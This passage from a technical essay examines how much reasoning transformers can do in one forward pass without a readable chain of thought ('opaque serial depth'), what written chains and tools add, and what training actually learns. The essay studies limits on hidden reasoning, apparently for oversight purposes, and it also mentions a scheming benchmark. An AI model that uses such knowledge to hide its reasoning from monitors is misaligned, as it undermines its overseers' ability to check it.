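*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by limiting the circuit's size. Its measure, NLS depth, allows at most 10^26 gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. A lookup table for every sequence of even rearrangements of five objects would reach that cap at sequences of about 14 moves. The circuit must also do what the original model does, apart from details such as rounding, so a shallower model with the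 same benchmark scores doesn't count.

They also give a stricter definition of which points people can read. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material people can understand, and its developers haven't added new kinds of output or retrained the model to use tokens as a code for something else. It still counts even if later reinforcement learning has made the chain hard to follow. A developer can therefore work out NLS depth from the design before training starts.

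Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth in open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

### Frontier models that answer at once

Models have become much better at answering without a chain of thought since GPT-4. If depth were what limited them in practice, this ability should have grown slowly, as depth has. Early evidence on this ability came from questions that require a model to recall one fact and use it to look up another, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models often failed at such questions without a chain of thought, even when they knew both facts.

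In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt built a new set of these questions, designed so that memorised answers and lucky guesses would rarely help. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Each fact the model must look up counts as one hop.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
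| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance at four hops. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to write the start of each answer and count any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

Recall seems to have been a bigger obstacle than depth. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 solved two-hop and three-hop problems perfectly, and four-hop problems more than 75 per cent of the time. The model therefore had enough layers for four lookups in sequence, but often couldn't retrieve the facts from its weights at the right moment.

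The filler tokens were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. They raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. Since filler adds no sequential steps, gains of this size suggest that these models were not using all the computation available in one pass. Part of the gain could come from the prompt's statement that the model will have extra space to work on the problem.

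Another way to track progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt applied this measure to easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. Subramani (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* that models before Astra had single-pass horizons of about two to three minutes, and that the figure doubled roughly once a year.

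GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, broke that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that single-pass horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The new estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where its performance falls off. The basic calculation gave 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, reduced this to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is just as rough, with an interval from under one minute to about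 an hour.

Scores on the individual benchmarks are firmer evidence, because they don't depend on how anyone fits a curve.

| Benchmark, answered without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
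| KenKen (an arithmetic puzzle on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no mistakes on the chained lookups, which went up to ten in a row. Filler still helped on some tasks. Counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, though shorter fillers lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 10 to 14 points.

Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Most are multi-hop questions. One requires a model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and find the element with that atomic number. Astra always answered it correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released shortly before Astra, did so 30 per cent of the time. Subramani then replaced "Belgrade" with longer descriptions. When the question identified the city as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube,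 Astra was right 70 per cent of the time. When it also identified the river only as the longest one through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20 per cent. Sol got neither version right. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three.

Not all of this should be credited to scale. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* that part of Astra's network passes its data through the same block of layers several times, although OpenAI says it limited this repetition. Subramani suspects the repetition gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Astra's training may also have differed from that of earlier models. Without comparisons of models that differ only in size, nobody outside the company can separate these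 causes.

Abilities with reasoning have grown faster. METR, the research group that introduced time horizons, reported in November 2026 that horizons with reasoning were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. That is about 40 to 100 times the estimate for Astra without a chain of thought, though METR's tasks are mostly about software and much less varied than those behind the Astra estimate. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra amounts to two to four doublings in less than a year. That would match or exceed METR's rate, but it is a single jump and coincided with a change in architecture.

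A time horizon in minutes can't be converted into a number of sequential steps. Subramani thinks the multi-hop questions Astra misses would take under two minutes for a person who knew the facts, yet Astra solves many mathematics problems that take people far longer. People spend much of their time on a hard problem trying out ideas, which a model may be able to do in parallel. A chain of obscure facts has to be followed in order, even if it is short.

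## Counting what intermediate steps add

The TC0 bound applies to a single forward pass, and a model that writes intermediate steps before answering makes another pass for each token. How much this extends what the model can compute depends on how many tokens it writes.

### How a written token adds a step

Within one pass, the top layer's results can't return to the bottom layer. But when the model writes a token, it turns its top vector into a symbol and places it at the next position, where the bottom layer reads it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out a computation about 100,000 layers deep, using the same weights for each token.

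One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. Some newer designs feed the vector itself back, which changes the architecture. Seventeen bits are more than enough to specify an arrangement of five cups, since there are only 120. The model writes the current arrangement after each swap. To get the next one, it finds the last arrangement it wrote and the next swap in the prompt, then looks up the result in a small table. This takes a few layers, however long the sequence is. Fifty cups have about 2^214 arrangements, so writing one out in full would take at least 13 tokens.

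The same idea works for any Boolean circuit. Li and colleagues number the gates so that each comes after its inputs, and the model writes one gate's value per token. The position encoding specifies the next gate's type and which two earlier values it takes as inputs. Attention fetches those values and the feed-forward network combines them. With T tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can evaluate any circuit with T gates, whatever its depth.

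However, the position encodings in this construction contain the circuit, so each input length needs its own set. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) calculate in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the number of steps simulated. If a model needs a trillion parameters to take a trillion steps, the construction is weak evidence about what real models can do.

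Li and colleagues also tested whether intermediate steps help only by adding information during training. They trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects, and gave some models the partial results as training labels without letting them write those results down. These models mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the partial results solved the task, even with very few layers.

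### From a few steps to a universal computer

The Peking University team that first connected intermediate steps to circuit bounds, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if it writes out the derivation as a person would. Merrill and Sabharwal replaced such individual cases with a general relation between the number of tokens and computing time. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right-hand side, it is

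TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) contains those that some transformer can solve after writing t tokens. The right-hand side holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. Each of the n + t positions attends to at most n + t others, and each comparison takes very little time.

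| Tokens written | With n = 10,000 | What the model can compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | 13 | Still only problems in TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| About n | 10,000 | All state tracking with a fixed number of states, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Any fixed power of n | 100 million for n² | Exactly the problems in P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
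| Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything a computer program can compute | Jiang and colleagues |

Merrill and Sabharwal had allowed that chains of about log n tokens might reach L, a larger class, but they knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help.

Chains of about n tokens are enough for the cups, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they cannot handle every context-free grammar (the kind of grammar that describes nested brackets and most programming languages) unless there is a parsing method that takes about n² steps. The fastest known method takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, which nobody knows how to do in about n² steps.

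The result in the third row was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. For every problem in P, including finding routes through one-way streets and chaining rules, a single fixed model can solve it if allowed to write enough intermediate steps. Conjectures such as TC0 ≠ P, even if true, would not rule this out.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló's earlier proof of the result in the last row relied on hard attention and numbers of unlimited precision. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for the softmax attention that real models use.

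### How a transformer imitates a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. At each step it looks at its state and the symbol under the head, writes a symbol, moves left or right, and enters a new state. Merrill and Sabharwal let each token record one such step. No token holds the whole tape, so the model has to work out from its own history what the current cell contains. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise how:

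1. Add up all the moves so far, counting a move right as +1 and a move left as −1. The total is the position of the head.

2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in the same position.

3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote then. If the head has never been there, the cell still has its original content.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes "a" and moves right, writes "b" and moves right, then writes "c" and moves left. The moves add up to +1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote "b", so it now reads "b".

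The first lookup is difficult because attention computes averages. At position i it produces h/i, where h is the position of the head, so the denominator changes with every token. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the denominator by rescaling the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) to length one, which leaves a vector that depends only on h. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the head positions match and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can pick out the match.

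The method works in theory, but the differences between scores are tiny. At cell 1,000, the neighbouring cell scores about 1 − 5 × 10^−13, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The proof also assumes hard attention and a normalisation step that ordinary transformers lack.

Jiang and colleagues avoid looking up positions by having the transformer imitate a machine with only a few counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Counters suit softmax attention, which is good at comparing how often different tokens have occurred. The result is complete as a theorem about what is possible, but according to Brösamle and Eckstein, the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of steps of the original Turing machine, so nobody could run a program that way.

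Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is closer to a real model. It uses softmax attention with rounding and writes a number of tokens proportional to the number of steps, but its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest computation it has to handle. They calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. Low precision is therefore not a good reason to doubt that written steps add power.

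### What the budget comes to

To track 1,000 swaps, a model can write 1,000 arrangements, which takes a few thousand tokens at most if it writes nothing else. An algorithm that takes n³ steps can require far more. For example, the textbook method for checking a string against a context-free grammar takes about a trillion steps on an input of 10,000 symbols. At one token per step and 100 tokens per second, the model would take about 317 years.

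The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can attend to, is a tighter limit. If the input and the chain must fit into a million tokens, a model can track nearly 500,000 swaps, using one token per swap in the input and one in the chain. An algorithm that takes n² steps fits only if the input has up to about 1,000 tokens, and one that takes n³ steps fits only up to about 100.

One way around this is to let the model write for a while, condense what it still needs into a summary, and continue from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that the context then has to grow only with the simulated machine's memory, not its running time. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudokus. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with one unbroken chain failed beyond a certain context length. Larger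 models handled long contexts better, but raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

Summaries don't help with the parsing example, because the textbook method fills in a table that it needs until the end. The table has about n²/2 entries, which is 50 million for 10,000 symbols.

These budgets are sufficient, but a shorter chain might do. A Turing machine must move along its tape cell by cell to reach a distant cell, whereas attention can access it directly. For finding a route through one-way streets, Merrill and Sabharwal's general theorem gives a budget of about n² tokens, but a construction by Amiri and colleagues needs only about E log V for E streets and V junctions. With 10,000 of each, the budget falls from 100 million tokens to about 130,000, up to a constant factor. The right-hand side of the relation above allows for a chain about as long as the square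 root of the running time. For a problem that requires a trillion steps, the theorem rules out chains much shorter than a million tokens but doesn't determine whether longer ones are enough.

### How short a chain can be

Proving that no shorter chain works is harder than finding a chain that works. Amiri and colleagues proved lower bounds on chain length for transformers with unique hard attention, where each head copies from a single position.

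Their argument starts with an input that is mostly blank. By carefully filling in a small fraction of it, they can draw the attention heads away from the blanks, so that every vector in the model depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c doesn't grow with the input. If the chain is much shorter than the input, they can then fill in the few symbols that each token of the chain depends on. This fixes the whole chain and the answer while most of the input is still blank. That is impossible for parity, because changing any single bit flips the answer. So the chain for parity must grow in proportion to the input, and the proof doesn't rely on any conjecture.

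The same argument gives linear lower bounds for finding the median of a list and for computing the middle digit of a product. Amiri and colleagues also used the Fourier transform to multiply two N-digit binary numbers with a chain of about N log N tokens. For two 1,000-digit numbers, that is about 10,000 tokens, up to a constant factor, compared with a million for long multiplication.

Filler tokens help much less. With unique hard attention, no polynomial number of dots is enough to compute parity. Experiments with erased chains by He and colleagues pointed the same way. For tasks with a known accuracy ceiling, they also prove that a chain can raise accuracy past the ceiling only if the model computes the chain sequentially, with more successive steps for longer inputs.

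In experiments by Amiri and colleagues, small transformers learned parity on strings of up to 500 bits when they wrote the running result after every bit, or after every second or third. They failed when the gaps were bigger. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini also wrote chains of thought whose length grew at least linearly with the length of the input.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, reach similar bounds from a different idealisation. They assume that, wherever the text is cut in two, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individually chosen tokens can cross the cut while the model produces one token. It follows that a model needs chains whose length is proportional to the input's to decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, to find two numbers in a list that sum with the last one to zero (modulo some m), or to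 find a route through a network of one-way links. But following k pointers through a table takes only k tokens, however long the table is.

Parity needs a chain that grows linearly with the input under the first idealisation but no chain under the second, because one bit is enough to carry the running result across the cut. Both idealisations can be far from the standard model, in which a softmax head computes majority in one pass by averaging over the input. These bounds therefore model what transformers do reliably and are not bounds on real transformers, at least not in the sense that TC0 is. There is some reason to trust them, because measured chains grow as predicted. They are worst-case results, so typical inputs may need shorter chains.

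The few proved lower bounds on chain length for softmax transformers are weak. Any problem outside TC0 needs more than about log n tokens. As Tomlinson and colleagues note, a problem that takes a computer t(n) steps needs a chain of at least about t(n)/n² tokens, but hardly any natural problem in P has a proved running-time lower bound that would make this useful.

### One long chain or many short ones

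Companies can also use computing power to run many chains at once, and take the most common answer or the one that passes a check. This finishes sooner than running one long chain and avoids long contexts. Whether it can replace a long chain depends on whether the task is serial.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a graph with two disconnected parts. The model gets a starting node and two destinations, and must say which destination can be reached from the start. If TC0 does not contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance, while one chain of polynomial length always gets the right answer. Voting adds little because a majority gate can do it, so the short chains and the vote together still form one shallow circuit.

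That theorem covers only extremely short chains. To compare more realistic lengths, Mirtaheri and colleagues assumed that a chain explores the network one junction at a time, moving only to neighbours of junctions it has already seen. Their network is a row of d stages, each with a short route of length l and a detour of length 2l. A chain of slightly more than 2ld steps nearly always reaches the end. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld steps, the advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a majority vote needs exponentially many chains. When d is large, no realistic number of extra chains can make up for cutting the length by a quarter.

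They then trained four-layer transformers on networks with dead ends as well as detours. One model learned from examples that showed only the shortest path to the destination, and another from full searches that included the wrong turns. With five stages, the first model never wrote a valid route when it picked its most likely token each time, while the second always did.

The short-path model behaved as if it chose at random at every junction. With five stages, a model that does this has a 1 in 768 chance of finding the shortest path, so it would need about 2,300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. A full search, by comparison, visits a few dozen junctions.

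Three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did noticeably better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting barely helped at shorter lengths.

The result does not necessarily extend to all reasoning. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested only this kind of task, and they found that once chains were long enough, using additional tokens for extra attempts helped more than lengthening the chains further. Many attempts also suit problems where a lucky guess is easy to check. But a forecaster who measures progress by total tokens should ask how many of them are generated in sequence rather than in separate attempts.

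### When the model can run a program

Most of the budgets above are irrelevant if the model can use a computer. With a code interpreter, it can track cups by writing a short program that is the same length for ten swaps as for ten million. A compiled program on one processor core would finish the trillion-step parsing job in minutes to an hour. The theorem is still true of the transformer, but it doesn't cover the combination of model and computer that people use.

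*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) proves that access to an interpreter strictly enlarges the set of solutions a model can produce. It also argues that even where a text-only solution exists, spelling out a complex algorithm in words would exceed any feasible token budget. The measurements in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) mostly agree. Models trained to use an interpreter solved more problems within a given number of attempts, and with shorter reasoning chains, but they showed hardly any gain on geometry problems.

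Tools help only with the part of a task that someone can write as a program. The model still has to understand the question, choose the right method, and get the data into the program. If the swaps are in a file, the program can read them, but if they are in the prompt, the model has to copy them out, which takes about as many tokens as tracking them without a tool. Copying is easier to get right than tracking, though, and it doesn't depend on depth.

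A forecast that models will never track a program's variables to their final values therefore needs the qualifier "without running the program". The qualified forecast may still interest people who study how models reason, but it is little help in judging whether the models will be useful to programmers.

### What remains of the ceiling

Some problems take too many steps to solve in general, even with chains and tools. Finding the best move in chess on boards of unlimited size provably takes exponential time, so no chain of polynomial length can do it on every board. If P ≠ NP, no such chain can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem either. An interpreter doesn't help, because it is also a computer and has the same limits. Trying every setting of 100 yes-or-no variables means going through about 10^30 cases, whether the model or the interpreter does it.

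This limit applies equally to transformers, human experts and any future architecture that runs on ordinary computers. It concerns the worst case, so programs can still solve many practical instances of a hard problem. People use programs every day to solve scheduling problems with thousands of variables, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

Errors are a more immediate obstacle. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

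H = ln 2 / −ln p.

If errors are independent, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at 99 per cent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to argue that once accuracy is high, an improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps can make the model's feasible tasks ten times longer, although people often cite the same formula as a reason for pessimism.

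Assuming that errors are independent can make estimates of accuracy on long tasks too high or too low. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that step accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks, but also notes that models may correct their own mistakes. A model that makes one error per 1,000 steps on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If it checks its work by doing each step three times and taking the majority answer, the chance rises to 99.7 per cent, using three times as many tokens, as long as the errors are independent. Repeating a step does not help if the model misreads the same symbol every time.

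A recent test of long computations used MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a 128-bit fingerprint. A single wrong bit during the procedure ruins the result. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model carry out the procedure as a sequence of 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier ones, and presents the outcome as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. If errors were independent, each call would need to be 99.65 per cent accurate for the whole sequence to have a 50 per cent chance of success. Language models are known to be weak at exact arithmetic on large numbers, so for that part the experiment repeated each basic operation and took the most common result.

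### Asking for a price instead of a possibility

A transformer can solve any problem in P if it can write enough tokens. A forecaster therefore learns more by estimating how many steps the best known method takes, how many tokens a model uses on each step, what the tokens cost, and how often a step goes wrong than by asking whether a transformer can solve the problem.

Theory gives the first number, up to constant factors, but the second has to be measured and can be surprisingly large. Tomlinson and colleagues gave their three tasks to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with inputs of 5 to 101 items. Without reasoning, accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its token count grew roughly in proportion to the input length. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at 101 items on two of the tasks, or roughly 80 to 90 per item. On one of those two, deciding whether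 there were more 1s than 0s, it was still right only about 75 per cent of the time on larger inputs.

Much of this is avoidable. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on the other two tasks at 101 items when its hidden reasoning was switched off and it was told to use exactly 200 words. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too tight. About two words per item were therefore enough, and better training could probably make current chains several times shorter. But if the linear lower bounds apply, chains will still have to grow with the length of the input.

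The next table assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, since prices vary between models and change quickly. It also assumes one token per step and an input of 10,000 items. It leaves out constant factors and the extra compute that attention needs as the context grows.

| Steps needed | Tokens | Cost | What ten times the budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (tracking swaps) | 10,000 | $0.10 | An input 10 times as long |
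| n log n (route finding) | 130,000 | $1.30 | Nearly 8 times as long |
| n² | 100 million | $1,000 | 3.2 times as long |
| n³ | 1 trillion | $10 million | 2.2 times as long |
| 2^n | About 10^3,010 | Out of reach | About 3 more items |

The last column matters most for a forecast about scaling. A tenfold fall in price has the same effect as a tenfold increase in budget. For tasks with linear chains, cheaper tokens allow proportionally longer inputs, so a forecast of a lasting limit is likely to fail within a few years. For tasks with cubic chains, progress will look slow even while prices fall sharply, and developers will have strong reason to use a program instead.

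Applied to the cups, this turns a vague forecast into a testable one. An example is that, by a given date, a model without tools will track 10,000 swaps with 95 per cent reliability for less than $10. At Gemini's rate of about 84 tokens per item, the chain would be 840,000 tokens long and cost $8.40 at the assumed price, so it would only just fit into a window of a million tokens. To be that reliable, the model could make only about one uncorrected error in 195,000 steps. Whether models learn to write such reliable chains depends on training.

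## Checking whether training finds what the architecture allows

An expressivity bound shows that training cannot fully solve a task outside the class, but not that training will solve one inside it. Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training data. Gradient descent can fail to find weights that solve the task, even when a theorist can write them down. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating formal results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

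### Why parity is hard to learn

David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but they found that gradient descent did not reach the same solution. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the transformer's difficulty to a property called sensitivity.

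A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. Averaged over all strings of 100 bits, it is 100 for parity, about 8 for majority, and 1 for reporting the first bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, a tiny random change to its weights is enough to ruin its performance.

1. On nearly all inputs, the first layer spreads its attention so widely that any single bit has only a small influence on the vectors at other positions, roughly in proportion to 1/n. For parity, flipping that bit must still reverse the answer.

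2. The model therefore has to magnify small differences. It can use large weights, or it can use layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are almost equal, the divisor is close to zero and small differences become large.

3. Write S for the average sensitivity, B for the average squared magnification, H for the number of heads and C for a constant that depends on the size of the weights. Then C · B ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n. For parity the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification. For majority and the first bit it does not grow.

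4. Extreme magnification needs entries that are almost exactly equal. A small random change to the weights makes them less equal, which reduces the magnification, and the sensitivity falls with it.

If a model that computes parity codes its answers as +1 and −1, a small change to its weights changes its output on long enough strings by an average squared amount close to 1 or more. A model that output 0 for every string would have an error of 1, so the altered model is no better than one that ignores its input. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in very narrow minima of the loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. The result also explains failures on longer strings, because a deviation from the exact solution that is harmless at 30 bits can make the model fail at 3,000.

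Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much the output changed when they perturbed the weights. For parity, this fragility rose steadily with length. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, when the model had to output the majority bit, the first bit or the average of the bits. When they let a model write the running parity after each bit, fragility stayed low even at about 300 bits, because each step then depends only on the last result and the next bit. Writing out steps can therefore help with a task that a transformer could in principle do in one pass, for a reason unrelated to TC0. Small transformers have also learned parity when given filler tokens.

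The theorem gives no length at which training must fail, and many of these models did learn parity at up to 30 bits. It also covers only encoders, and it describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) takes a similar approach and links functions like parity to larger weights and a more sharply curved loss. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) calls parity provably unlearnable for long enough inputs. But its theorem also classes the first-bit task as unlearnable, and Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learn that task well. So "unlearnable" in this sense is a poor predictor of whether transformers learn a task at the lengths people have tested.

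*Sometimes less is more* (2026) finds that transformers' preference for insensitive functions helps them learn from noisy data, but often stops them from fitting complex features when a simpler pattern explains part of the data.

### Shortcuts that work at one length

Transformers can learn parity on much longer strings if the training data contain more guidance. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained models with 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that recognise regular languages. The tasks included parity and tracking five objects. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of 100 symbols. They trained the models on at most a million sequences, far too few for the models to have memorised the answers.

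The training data gave the correct state after every symbol, so a model learning parity was also trained on the answer for every prefix of each string. When Liu and colleagues hid most of these intermediate states on the five-object task, transformers sometimes failed to learn it, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, still succeeded. Even when the data included every state, training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as training continued.

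A 16-layer model cannot process 100 symbols one after another, so it must have learned what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, a solution with far fewer layers than steps. One shortcut, which works for every automaton, is to combine neighbouring moves in pairs. Solvable automata, such as the clock and the four-object system, also have shortcuts of constant depth. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that these automata can be broken down into counters that wrap round and memory cells that keep the last value written, and one transformer layer can imitate either part. But the four-object experiments of Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that training does not always produce such a solution.

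For parity, the shortcut is to count the 1s with evenly spread attention and then look up whether the count is odd. The feed-forward network has to memorise the answer for each count. The number of 1s is below 35 or above 65 in only about two of every thousand random 100-bit strings, so training includes few examples of such counts. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they moved the share of 1s away from one half, which this explanation predicts.

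Accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings, which contain counts that never appeared in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that training covered every position, helped but did not solve the problem. The LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect. So did that of a transformer that wrote down each state and whose attention favoured recent tokens, because it no longer had to count.

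A score above 99 per cent can therefore come from a method that fails on longer or less typical inputs. A forecaster who wants to know whether a model has learned a general procedure should test it on both kinds of input.

### A programming language that predicts length generalisation

Length generalisation is the ability to solve a task on inputs longer than any seen in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) predicts it from whether the task has a program in C-RASP, a small language that Andy Yang and David Chiang designed to match what attention does easily.

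A C-RASP program computes yes-or-no properties and counts for every position in a text. It can check which symbol is there, combine properties with AND and NOT, count the earlier positions that have a property, and add, subtract or compare counts. An extended version can also look back a fixed distance and use the remainder of a position number divided by a fixed number.

A program can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s by counting each and comparing the counts. To check whether "ab" occurs anywhere, a program marks every b that directly follows an a and tests whether there is at least one mark. No such program can compute parity, because comparing counts can show which is larger but not whether a count is odd or even.

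Huang and colleagues connect these programs to training through an idealised learner. For each n, the learner picks a transformer that is right on every input up to length n/2 and is nearly as simple as possible. Simpler transformers have fewer layers and heads, lower precision, smaller weights and less attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is right at every length up to n. Because the program exists, a fairly simple solution exists at all lengths, so the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long.

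To show that no C-RASP program can do a task, Huang and colleagues split the text in half. The information a program needs from the first half fits into about log n bits, because it consists of a fixed number of counts and some information about the last few symbols. Copying an arbitrary string requires the whole first half, so no program can do it. No program can add two n-digit numbers either, but majority has one of the simplest programs. Circuit classes rank addition and majority in the opposite order, because addition is in AC0 and majority is not.

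| Task, answered without a chain of thought | Circuit class | C-RASP program | Trained transformers on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | TC0 | Yes | Succeed |
| Copying a string with no repeated symbols | AC0 | Yes | Succeed |
| Copying a string with repeated symbols | AC0 | No | Struggle |
| Adding two numbers | AC0 | No | Struggle |
| Parity | TC0 | No | Fail |
| Deciding whether the last non-blank symbol is a "b" | AC0 | No | Fail |

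Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150, counting a string as correct only if the model was right at every step. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages that have programs and failed on the four that provably have none. The results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the theory.

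All 25 tasks are in TC0, so the TC0 bound was no help in telling the easy ones from the hard ones.

Some of this success was hindsight, since most of the tasks came from earlier studies and the researchers knew of many of the failures before they had the theory. They also chose their training settings by performance on lengths up to 100, so only lengths 101 to 150 were a clean test. A later experiment eases both concerns. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages with C-RASP programs and fell with length for the others.

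The theory does not yet give forecasters numerical predictions. It guarantees success for large enough n but does not specify how large, and it assumes that the learner sees every shorter input and fits them all perfectly. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) begins to address this by deriving bounds on the number of training examples from C-RASP programs.

No C-RASP program can track the cups. Let each 1 in a string mean "swap the first two cups" and each 0 mean "leave them alone". The first cup ends up in its original place exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a program that tracked the cups would also compute parity, which no C-RASP program can do. A forecast of failure on longer sequences therefore no longer depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, but it does depend on real training behaving like the idealised learner.

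### Whether learned chains extend to longer problems

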